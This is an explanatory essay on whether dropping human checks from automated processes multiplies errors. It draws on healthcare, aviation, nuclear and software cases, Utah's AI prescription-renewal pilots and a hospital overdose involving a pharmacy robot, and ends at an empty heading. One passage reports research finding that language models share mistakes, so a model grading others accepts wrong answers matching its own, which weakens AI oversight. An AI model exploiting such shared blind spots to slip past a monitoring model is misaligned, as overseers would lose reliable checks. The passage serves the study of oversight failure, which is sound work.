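# Whether removing human checks from automated processes multiplies errors: evidence from healthcare, aviation, industry and government

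## What does it mean to remove a human check from an automated process?

A human check is a point in a process where a person looks at an item or action and can stop or correct it before it takes effect. Many workplaces automate in two steps. First, a machine or software takes over a task from people, but a person still checks each result. For example, a pharmacist opens the bag that a robot has packed, or a clerk reads a letter before it goes out. Later, the workplace removes this check when the machine has a good record or the person has become too slow or too expensive.

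Critics of removing human checks argue that a machine repeats its mistakes. A tired pharmacist who picks up the wrong bottle harms one patient, but a robot with the wrong bottle in one of its slots makes the same mistake every time somebody orders that medicine, until somebody notices. Defenders answer that machines make fewer mistakes, and that the people who used to check them missed many of those mistakes anyway. Hospitals, airlines, factories, stock exchanges and welfare offices have all had some version of this argument.

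### Where the checks sit

For example, a hospital doctor might type an order for a tablet. A pharmacist checks whether the drug and dose make sense for the patient. A dispensing machine picks the tablet, seals it in a bag and prints a label, and a technician compares the bag with the order. At the bedside, a nurse reads the label, scans its barcode, confirms the patient's name and hands over the tablet.

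The three human checks catch different errors. The pharmacist can spot a dose ten times too high but cannot see what the machine later puts in the bag. The technician can see that a white tablet should have been a yellow capsule, but mostly takes the order as given. The nurse knows the patient and may wonder why he is suddenly getting a diabetes pill. But the machine also produced the label and barcode that the nurse scans, so the scan will match even if the machine has put the wrong tablet behind the right label. An independent check does not rely on the data, software or judgement it is checking, so the nurse's scan is not independent.

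Suppose the hospital now drops the technician's visual check of the bag. This changes little for an order with a wrong dose, because the pharmacist still reads the order. But if the machine contains the wrong tablets, the nurse becomes the last person who can catch the error, and may not have been told so. The pharmacy also loses a way of finding faults in the machine. If the technician had found three wrong bags from the same slot in one morning, someone would have gone to check the slot.

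### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for keeping a person involved, but it covers very different arrangements. A person may have to approve each item before it goes out, monitor a process that runs by itself with the power to step in, or review samples or totals afterwards. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that the phrase hides such differences, including whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts unless somebody stops it. That default matters when the person is busy or away, because work awaiting approval piles up while monitored work still goes out.

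Utah is moving one process, in stages, from human approval beforehand to human review afterwards. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines through an AI service from the company Doctronic. The patient photographs the old label. The software compares it with an electronic prescription record, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and sends a renewal to the pharmacy if the answers fit the guidelines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the schedule of checks. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals, once a month. Pharmacists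 provide another check throughout, since each renewal is marked as the AI's and they can refer it to a doctor.

From patient 251 on, a renewal can reach the pharmacy before a doctor reads it. This important change is easy to miss because doctors still read every case. If a renewal reaches the pharmacy on Monday and a doctor reads it on Thursday, the doctor can no longer stop it and can only prevent the next one.

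Reviewing only a monthly sample weakens the review further, more for isolated errors than for shared faults. An isolated error, meaning a mistake that affects one item and does not repeat by itself, has at least a nine in ten chance of never being seen by a doctor. A shared fault is one defect that makes many items wrong in the same way. If a bad entry in the software causes errors in 100 renewals in a month, a random sample should contain five to ten of them. A reviewer then has a fair chance of seeing the pattern, but only after the 100 patients have received their tablets.

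The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It wrote that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. That was true only of the first stage, which was already due to end under the agreement. A second Utah pilot, in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments, has similar stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription in a first stage of 100 patients. In a second stage of 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued, and then moves to reviewing a weekly sample once that stage ends.

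### Three claims that sound like one

The claim that removing human checks multiplies errors can mean that more errors get through, that a larger share of items is wrong, or that a single fault does more damage before anyone stops it. People switch between these meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

In a hypothetical clinic, doctors renew 1,000 prescriptions a month and get 10 wrong. The clinic then hands renewals to software that no one checks. Because the software is quick and cheap, the volume rises to 5,000 a month, of which 20 are wrong. Twice as many errors now reach patients, but the error rate has fallen from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. Opponents and sellers of the software can therefore both cite accurate figures.

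Neither figure captures how the errors bunch together. At that rate the software makes 240 errors a year. They might come as 20 unrelated slips a month. Or the software might run cleanly for most of the year and then, after a bad update, send 240 people double the dose of the same heart drug within a week. The yearly count and the yearly share are identical, and the second year is much worse for the hospital that has to treat everyone at once. Here what matters most is the time to detection: how long a fault runs before somebody or something notices it. (A shared fault does have one merit. Once somebody finds it, a single correction ends it, which is more than anyone can say of 240 separate lapses of attention.)

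Whether removing a check increases errors also depends on the comparison. A machine without its checker will nearly always let through more errors than the same machine with one, unless the checker was also spoiling correct items. How many more depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong items that the check was stopping. Compared with the people it replaced, the unchecked machine may let through more errors or fewer.

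### The case for taking people out

Defenders mostly make the second comparison. Doctronic says in its proposal to Utah that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. If that is right, the check Utah is removing was little more than a signature for many patients. A slow check also harms people who run out of medicine while they wait. Doctronic cites estimates of $100 billion to $300 billion a year for the direct health-care cost of patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, though late renewals can explain only part of that.

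Both sides can cite the early results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. They objected to the rest, about one in eleven. An objection does not prove an error, the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

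There is also doubt about whether human checkers actually check. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ben Green, who found no empirical support for the belief that requiring human oversight of government algorithms improves them. He argued that such rules let agencies adopt flawed software and avoid the blame. Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person made the results worse. This counts against the view that human approval always helps, but it does not quite apply to checks. The survey compared joint work with the better party working alone, and a person who shares every decision with a machine has a different job from one who only looks for gross mistakes. Still, checkers are people, and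 people tend to follow a machine's output against other evidence (automation bias) and to ignore warnings that have mostly proved unimportant (alert fatigue).

Critics respond by pointing to nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which have unusually good safety records. Researchers found that people there kept things safe by constantly adjusting to events that no procedure had foreseen. A person looking at a bag of tablets can likewise notice a fault that nobody thought to list.

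### Layers with holes

That finding appears in *Human error*, a short paper by the British psychologist James Reason (2000), which also contains the best-known picture of how checks work together. Reason described hazardous systems as having many layers of defence, including engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people, and procedures. Each layer is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, shut and move, and harm usually comes only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. The idea took about ten years to reach this form and owes a good deal to Reason's contemporary John Wreathall, according to Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*.

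Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a nurse picking up the wrong bag, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers. They include thin staffing, alarms that nobody trusts and construction flaws, and they can lie dormant for years before something triggers them. A wrong setting in a dispensing machine is a latent condition, and so are most shared faults.

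The picture is reassuring because multiplying small chances gives a much smaller one. If three checks each miss one wrong item in ten, and the misses are independent, one wrong item in a thousand gets past all three. Reason's paper does not state that the layers fail independently, but the drawing suggests it. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance.

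In practice, the checks fail together more often than that. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an explainer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Three checks should prevent this: the marking on the X-ray, the surgeon's signature on the patient's skin, and a second look at the records and the signature in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail at once. A hurried technician may mislabel the film, and the surgeon may first meet the patient when he is already unconscious on the operating table. Engineers call this a common failure mode, and AHRQ describes such combined failures as distressingly common in health care.

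So the harm from removing a check depends on which errors it catches that the other checks miss. Two nurses who both rely on the machine's printed label can miss the same labelling error, so removing one of them may do little harm. A technician who recognises tablets by sight can catch an error that both nurses would miss. Counting checks can also overstate the protection they give. The physician Bob Wachter, in an account excerpted by Longreads, described how a young hospital patient received a massive overdose of antibiotics. The ordering software and the pill-dispensing robot worked correctly, and the lapses came afterwards, among the people.

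Specialists do not agree on which safety measures fit the model. Perneger surveyed 85 people who said they knew it well, most of them working in health-care quality and policy. Asked how to make care safer in the model's terms, 89 percent chose plugging a hole and only 32 percent chose adding a slice, although both are consistent with the model.

### What incidents, comparisons and experiments can show

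Most of what the public knows about unchecked automation comes from incident reports. A good investigation can trace one fault from a settings screen to a patient, which shows the mechanism better than any other source. It cannot show how often such faults happen, because nobody counts the bags that came out right. Reason remarked that successful outcomes "rarely call attention to themselves", which applies both to technicians who catch errors every week and to a robot that runs unchecked for ten years without trouble.

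The accident model investigators use also affects what they find, because its assumptions shape their analysis, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. Investigators who use the Swiss cheese model, which represents safeguards as layers, will look for a missing safeguard, and after an accident it is nearly always possible to name a check that would have helped.

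An absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request at the time, so the record reflects the work of the software and the doctors together. The numbers are also small. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests from January through September, according to figures that the radio station KUER published in October 2026 and that Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) repeats. Even if somebody had followed up all 600 and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about one in 200.

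Before-and-after studies compare error rates, such as a hospital's errors per thousand doses before and after it installs a robot. But the robot usually arrives with barcodes, new shelving and retrained staff, so the study measures the combined effect. Removing a check creates a more serious problem, because the people who caught the errors were often the people who recorded them. The recorded number can therefore fall while the real one rises. A study can avoid this only if somebody outside the process inspects the finished items in both periods.

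Experiments can study the check in isolation. Researchers plant a known number of errors in a set of items, give some participants a machine's advice and others none, and count what each group catches. Knowing the total lets them calculate a catch rate, which a working pharmacy almost never can. But the task is simpler than real work. The sessions are short, participants know they are being watched, and no phone calls interrupt them. Planted errors also tend to be far more frequent than real ones, and a volunteer who meets ten in an hour has more reason to stay alert than a technician who meets one a month. A laboratory catch rate may therefore overstate how well technicians catch errors at work, although technicians know the medicines and volunteers may be seeing them for the first time.

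## How does one fault in an automated process become many errors?

Suppose a hospital's dispensing machine fills 100 of every 100,000 bags incorrectly, an error rate *e* of 0.1 percent. A technician checks every bag and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, so errors reach the wards at a rate of *e*(1−*c*). If *c* is 0.8, she catches 80 of the 100 wrong bags and 20 reach the wards. If the hospital removes her check, all 100 reach the wards.

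If a machine makes errors at rate *e* and a check catches a share *c* of them, removing the check raises the rate of uncaught errors from *e*(1−*c*) to *e*, a factor of 1/(1−*c*). This factor is the same however accurate the machine is. Removing a check that caught 80 percent of errors multiplies the errors getting through by five. If the check caught half, they double, and if it caught a tenth, they rise by only about 11 percent. The increase therefore depends on the share of errors that real checkers catch, which experiments can measure.

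Managers usually compare the machine with the process it replaced. If people used to fill 1 percent of bags wrongly and a colleague caught 80 percent of those mistakes, 200 wrong bags in every 100,000 reached the wards, compared with 100 from the unchecked machine. In general, an unchecked machine beats a checked manual process when its error rate is below the manual rate times (1−*c*), where *c* is the share of mistakes the checkers catch. Here, that means below 0.2 percent. The case for automation is easier to make in hospitals whose checkers catch fewer mistakes. If they caught only a tenth, the machine would need to stay below 0.9 percent.

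The hospital in this example makes half as many errors as it did last year, but five times as many as it would if it had kept the technician on. It cannot tell from a before-and-after comparison whether stopping 80 wrong bags in every 100,000 is worth her salary.

### A fault that repeats

A single loading mistake can produce many wrong bags, unlike the separate accidents considered so far. Suppose somebody loads the wrong tablets into one slot of a machine that packs 100 bags an hour for 20 hours a day. If 2 percent of the bags come from that slot, the machine produces two wrong bags an hour, or 40 a day. The total number of wrong items is the number produced per hour, times the share affected, times the hours until someone notices the fault. If nobody notices for 30 days, or 600 working hours, that is 100 × 0.02 × 600 = 1,200 wrong bags.

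Google Cloud similarly advises engineers who run large computer services to rank risks by how long a failure takes to detect and repair, how often failures occur, and how they affect users. Repair time also matters in the pharmacy if the machine keeps running while someone looks for the key to the slot.

If a technician sees every bag and can stop the machine, the first wrong bag gets past her with probability 1−*c*, the first two both get past her with probability (1−*c*)², and so on. The sum of this series, (1−*c*)/*c*, is the average number of wrong bags that get out before she catches one.

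| Catch rate | Rise in isolated errors when the check goes | Average wrong bags from a shared fault before the first catch | Wrong bags from the same fault, unchecked for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 9 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 | 1,200 |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 0.25 | 1,200 |

The technician in the top row misses nine wrong bags in ten, so she catches few isolated errors. But against a shared fault, she cuts the number of wrong bags that get through from 1,200 to nine. She gets 40 chances a day to notice the same mistake and needs only one, because the bag she catches leads the pharmacy to the slot. A manager looking at her record might still reasonably conclude that she wasn't needed.

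Nine is an average, and about one time in ten, 22 or more wrong bags will get past her. She may also take the first wrong bag she catches for a one-off and simply replace it. If it takes three catches before anyone looks at the slot, the average triples to 27.

The size of the gap depends on the assumed 30 days, and a nurse or patient might notice the fault sooner. If a patient complained on the first day, the fault would produce about 40 wrong bags without a check, and the inattentive technician would prevent only 31 of them. Checks are most useful for catching faults that nobody later in the process would notice.

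Sampling keeps some of this benefit. A technician who inspects one bag in 20 and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones she sees will catch 4 percent of wrong bags overall, so on average 24 get through before she catches one. But she has to inspect them while the machine is running, not once a month as in the later stages of Utah's scheme.

### When the checker cannot stop it

The formula (1−*c*)/*c* assumes that the technician has a fresh chance of catching each wrong bag, which is often untrue. She might spot every tablet of the wrong colour or shape but miss every tablet of the wrong strength that looks identical to the right one. Suppose five kinds of fault are equally common, and she catches every error of four kinds and none of the fifth. Her overall catch rate is still 0.8, but one shared fault in five runs for the full 30 days, so an average of 240 wrong bags per fault get past her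 instead of 0.25. A catch rate measured on a mixture of errors can therefore be a very poor guide to what happens when one particular error repeats.

She also needs the authority to stop the machine. If she can only swap the bad bag for a good one and fill in a form, she only catches errors one at a time. If she catches 80% of the 1,200 wrong bags, she stops 960 and the other 240 go out.

The process also has to be slow enough for a person to intervene in time. If the machine runs until somebody stops it, errors accumulate while that person works out what has happened. At two wrong bags an hour, a ten-minute delay usually adds no errors, but at 1,000 wrong actions a second, a ten-second delay adds 10,000. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Gizmodo reported that Paul Scharre, who helped write US military policy on autonomous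 weapons, had a similar concern about how much damage a fully autonomous weapon could do before anyone was able to intervene.

### Checks that fail together

Adding more checks may help less than expected, because parts that look separate often fail together. Engineers calculate the benefit of a backup part by multiplying the parts' small chances of failure, which assumes that they fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that regulators find this method useful because it lets manufacturers demonstrate levels of reliability that no laboratory test could confirm.

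In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The engines restarted below the cloud, and the aircraft landed safely in Jakarta. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up 39 seconds into its first flight because its guidance computer could not handle a number its own software had produced. The backup computer was identical and shut down within milliseconds for the same reason.

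Separate parts can also fail together because the same people worked on them. All three engines on a Lockheed L-1011 failed because the same mechanics had refitted each one without the seals that stop oil leaking. Downer notes that airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. A pharmacy could copy this by having one person load the machine and another check what went into it.

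Building the backup differently only partly protects against shared failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) had programmers at two universities work separately to write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable by itself, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of the method replied that better development practices would have prevented the versions from failing together. Downer reads the research as showing that varied designs fail together less often than identical ones, but more often than independent ones would.

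The same problem arises when one AI system checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models, the systems behind chatbots, to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may arise only because certain wrong answers are easy to mistake for right ones, for people as well as models. But pairs of more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.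 The number of companies whose models a system uses may therefore overstate how varied those models are, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out.

### The same average with a different worst case

Errors that happen all at once are harder to predict and cope with than the same number spread over a year. Suppose one machine makes between about 80 and 120 isolated errors in most years. A second makes no isolated errors, but has a one-in-twelve chance each year of a shared fault that produces 1,200 wrong bags. Both average 100 errors a year, but in a bad year the first machine makes about 120 and the second makes 1,200.

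A trial would favour the second machine. Its chance of running without an error is 92 percent over one year and 65 percent over five. After an error-free trial, the hospital could cite that record when it proposed to remove the technician, but it would have learned almost nothing about the fault she was there to catch.

One fault can also become many errors when copies of the same software make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten copies of one language model into a market where they bet on the answers to questions. The correlation ρ between any two copies' errors was about 0.68. By the usual formula, *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)ρ), ten such copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy working alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. The copies were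 all correct or all wrong far more often than independent forecasters would be.

### Perrow on tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying how small failures spread after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half of the reactor core melted. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) blamed two features of hazardous systems. The first, complexity, lets small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The second, tight coupling, means that steps happen in a fixed order with no room for delay and little slack, so trouble spreads before people understand it. At Three Mile Island, the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures separately, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators' training led them to make things worse. Perrow called such accidents "normal"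 because they are built into the system, however rarely they happen.

The wrong tablets in the slot are a failure of a single component, not a system accident. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* separates the two and describes component failures as preventable and far more common. It also classes assembly lines as simple, linear systems, and a dispensing robot is much closer to an assembly line than to a reactor. So the full theory explains little about most shared faults.

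The idea of coupling still applies, though. The time that a tray of bags spends waiting for the technician's check provides slack. If a colleague rings during that time to say that the delivery was mislabelled, the pharmacy can hold the whole tray. A hospital that drops the check usually drops the wait too, because saving that time was part of the aim. Even if the technician would have missed the fault, others then have less time to catch it before it reaches the patient.

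Perrow also described a dilemma he thought no one had solved. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion, but complex systems need people close to the work who are free to act, because only they can make sense of several small things going wrong at once. He found that designers and managers of risky systems tended to favour central control.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents, that its terms are badly defined, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and coupling matter but think Perrow was far too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky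 into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. Likewise, a pharmacy could pack tomorrow's bags today, so that even without a technician it would have some hours to recall them.

Dulac and colleagues also warn that backups protect against random failures but not against design mistakes. They write that most accidents involving software stem from a misunderstanding of what the software was supposed to do. The program then does exactly what its programmers intended, so a second copy would repeat the error. A person who knows what the patient needs might object, if she sees enough of the case to recognize the problem.

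### Sagan on safeguards that backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards on its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes three ways Sagan thought this could happen. An added part can fail and bring down everything else, as when a new guard works for the terrorists. People can slack off because they expect a colleague to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. People who feel safer may also take more risks.

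Safeguards have sometimes caused accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show how adding backups can increase risk. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on any single working engine. With two engines the chance of disaster is 2.8 percent. With four it is 3.9 percent, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of every engine failing. Boeing made a similar argument, with much smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

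The important mechanism in human checks is shirking, where each checker relaxes because another is there. If one technician catches 75 percent of errors, adding a second, equally good technician who works independently raises the total to 94 percent. If shirking lowers each technician's catch rate to 60 percent, the pair still catches 84 percent. The pair lets more errors through than one technician alone only if both fall below 50 percent. That would be a large drop, but it could happen if each initials the form because the other has.

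Sagan's own illustration was harsher. It assumed that one guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84 percent effective, five are only 56 percent effective, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this collapse happens because Sagan subtracts a fixed amount for each guard. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, combined effectiveness rises well above Sagan's peak and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there. Extra guards might even make each one more effective, since guards at some plants had said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of beating.

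Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a guard force to test the three mechanisms. Infiltration made the system backfire, shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, and overconfidence did not cause a backfire by itself. But the simulation took most of its structure from Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show what the mechanisms' effects would be but not how strong they are in practice.

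Sagan's reasoning also supports an argument for removing checks. If a second checker makes the first one lazy, taking the second away should make the first more careful. A nurse who knows that nobody in the pharmacy has checked the bag may well look at the tablets more closely. But somebody has to tell her, and she can catch a mistake only if the wrong tablets look different enough from the right ones.

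Bunn thought theory alone could not settle how strong these effects are, and proposed measuring them by varying the number of guards in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. A pharmacy could run a similar test more cheaply by planting wrong bags among the right ones and counting how many the staff catch, first with one technician on duty and then with two.

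## What happened when a hospital stopped checking its pharmacy robot?

In 2013 a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets at once, when the correct dose was one. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. Bob Wachter, then UCSF's chief of hospital medicine, interviewed the staff involved and built a book, *The Digital Doctor* (2015), around the overdose. Critics of automation cite the case because a robot packed the tablets, and the hospital no longer had a pharmacist check the robot's work.

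### One tablet for every kilogram

The boy, whom Wachter calls Pablo Garcia, had a rare condition that causes repeated infections and bowel trouble. He had come in for a colonoscopy, and a junior doctor ordered him Septra, an antibiotic. She first wrote the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, as is common for children. A pharmacist then asked her to change it to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet.

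Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine’s computer age*, a review of Wachter's book, explains how the correction went wrong. The doctor typed 160, meaning 160 mg in total. But the hospital had set up its ordering software to keep whichever unit the doctor had used last, so the new order read 160 mg per kilogram. The number of tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, which gives:

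160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

Because the mistaken rate happened to equal the strength of a tablet, the order came to one tablet for every kilogram he weighed. (Some accounts round the dose up to 39.)

The original order was probably close to right. A commenter on Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, used a rate of 5 mg per kilogram. At that rate the boy needed about 193 mg, or 1.2 tablets, which would explain why the pharmacist wanted the dose rounded to 160 mg, or one tablet. The attempt to lower the dose by 33 mg therefore raised it by about 6,000 mg. If nobody had checked the first order, the boy would probably have come to no harm.

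### Two people who could have stopped the order

The software warned that the new dose was too high, but the doctor dismissed the alert. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient safety website.

At UCSF, a pharmacist had to approve every doctor's order for a child before it went to a nurse, as Wachter explains in *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of The Digital Doctor. The pharmacist that afternoon was Benjamin Chan. In Wachter's account, Chan had also asked for the correction, and he too dismissed a warning. He had asked for 160, and the new order said 160. A pharmacist who had never seen the first order might have read the new one more carefully, including the unit.

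The hospital's investigation blamed the working conditions as much as the people. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), in *The downsides of automating health care*, lists some of its findings. The ordering program was too complicated, the seventh-floor pharmacy was busy and full of distractions, and staff had seen too many alerts. The hospital's culture may also have discouraged people from questioning their seniors or the computer. (Skeptical Scalpel is the pen name of a surgeon.)

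### The robot and the nurse

The approved order went to a packing robot that UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot takes medicines from shelves, seals the pills in barcoded packets and binds the packets on plastic rings. A van then carries them to locked cabinets on the wards. The boy's tablets filled about six rings.

A pharmacist used to check what the robot had packed. Chan told Wachter why the hospital had dropped the check: "you're paying so much money because it's so accurate". Technicians still handled the packages, but only to sort them into bins by destination. Someone may well have held all six rings that day with no reason to question the number of tablets.

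The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at UCSF for about ten months, in her first job after nursing school, according to *The Nurse*, another chapter of The Digital Doctor. She normally worked in intensive care and was covering a ward she didn't know. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) describes what she did when she found the tablets. The dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first packet, and the screen showed that the boy should have 39 tablets. She wondered whether he was part of some research programme. Then she unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had little reason to object.

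The scan could only confirm that the packet matched the order. It may have done some harm, because it looked like a second opinion when Levitt had doubts. Carr argues that the sealed, barcoded packets had the same effect and more or less guaranteed that she would overrule her own judgement. Without a scanner, she would have had to resolve her doubt another way, perhaps by interrupting the head nurse.

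### What the missing check was for

The robot made no mistake, since it received an order for 38½ tablets and packed that number. A filling error is a mismatch between the order and the package, such as a 5 mg tablet in place of a 2.5 mg one. An order error is a mistake in the order itself, and it reaches the patient even when the package matches the order.

The check that UCSF had dropped was mainly for filling errors. A pharmacist who compared the rings with the order would have found the same number on both and could properly have signed. He could have prevented the overdose only by also asking whether anyone should take 38 tablets of Septra at once. People do ask such questions, so the check might have helped, though that was not its main purpose. When the hospital decided that the robot was accurate enough to run unchecked, it judged the check by the errors it was meant to catch, not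 by what else a pharmacist might have noticed while looking at the packages.

The case is therefore good evidence that an error can get through where a check used to be, but it does little to support the larger claim that automation multiplies errors, because one boy received one wrong dose. If the doctor's next order had been correct, the robot would have packed it correctly.

The ordering screen was the closest thing in this case to a shared fault, because its default unit could mislead any doctor who re-entered a child's dose. But it could harm a patient only if the doctor overlooked the unit and everyone after her let the order through. A bad default like this makes isolated errors more common without making every order wrong.

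*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) describes a similar case. When a 33-year-old man with epilepsy was being sent home from hospital, his doctor meant to prescribe 500 mg of phenytoin once a day, but the software defaulted to three times a day. The doctor didn't notice, overrode a warning about the dose, and prescribed three times the intended amount. The patient took it for two days, until his mother saw that he was having difficulty walking and rang the medical team. The hospital then changed the default to once a day for all later patients.

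Baysari and colleagues also studied two commercial prescribing systems and counted the errors that occurred because doctors failed to change an incorrect default time for giving a medicine. One system had 17 such errors per 100 admissions and the other had 3. Doctors left defaults unchanged in both systems, and the design seems to have determined how often this caused an error, although differences between the hospitals' patients and staff could explain part of the gap. Most timing errors are far less dangerous than an overdose.

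Wachter blamed design too, and did not want to go back to paper. In an interview, UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said that patients were far safer with computers than without them. A paper order could go through as many as 50 steps before the patient got the medicine, and illegible handwriting also caused errors. A visit to Boeing impressed Wachter, because its engineers sat behind pilots for thousands of hours and watched them use a new cockpit before any airline flew it. If the hospital had similarly watched a few tired junior doctors correct children's doses, it might have found the problem with the units before it affected a patient.

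### Would a person packing the tablets have noticed?

Carr writes that a pharmacist or technician would "almost certainly" have seen that something was wrong. Skeptical Scalpel, a surgeon, writes that twenty years earlier a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets would probably have questioned the order, and most nurses would have balked at giving them. Another reader of Carr's blog objected that people make plenty of mistakes when they count pills all day, and that nobody records them.

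UCSF still filled some orders by hand. In *The Robot*, also from The Digital Doctor, Wachter describes watching technicians do this in the seventh-floor pharmacy. When a pharmacist approved an order, a printer produced a label, and a technician read it and poured the pills from a bottle or tore them off a blister strip. If the boy's order had gone to a technician, she would have had to gather 38 and a half tablets. Unlike an on-screen warning, that work can't be dismissed with a click, and it would have taken so much longer than a one-tablet order that she would have looked at the label again.

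Levitt's behaviour suggests the opposite. She handled the tablets herself, thought there were a lot of them and still gave them to the boy. To catch an error, a checker has to notice it and then act on it, and Levitt did only the first. Suppose a technician had a 95 percent chance of noticing that 38 tablets was a lot and, having noticed, a 60 percent chance of querying them. Her chance of catching this error would be 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 percent.

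A technician might have found it easier to speak up than Levitt, who was on an unfamiliar ward with a busy superior. The pharmacist worked in the same room, so she could have asked him in a few seconds. But he had just approved the label, and to question it she would have had to suggest to a more senior colleague that he had missed something obvious.

The size of the error also matters. A community pharmacy filled the epilepsy patient's prescription without questioning it, although it was for three times the intended dose. Baysari mentions no robot in that case. A triple dose can look like a high dose for a hard-to-treat patient, but the boy's tablets were 38 times the right dose, which looks like a mistake. A person packing them would more likely than not have stopped them, although "almost certainly" is too strong. The same person would have been much less likely to catch a double or triple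 dose.

The hospital also had other ways to stop the order. The reader who worked out the boy's dose proposed that the software compare each order with the patient's weight and tell the doctor in capital letters when the dose was probably lethal. But UCSF's software had already given a warning, and two people had dismissed it. A limit that required a second doctor's agreement would have been harder to get past, but it would also have delayed the occasional patient who needed an unusual dose.

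### Error rates before and after a robot in Kobe

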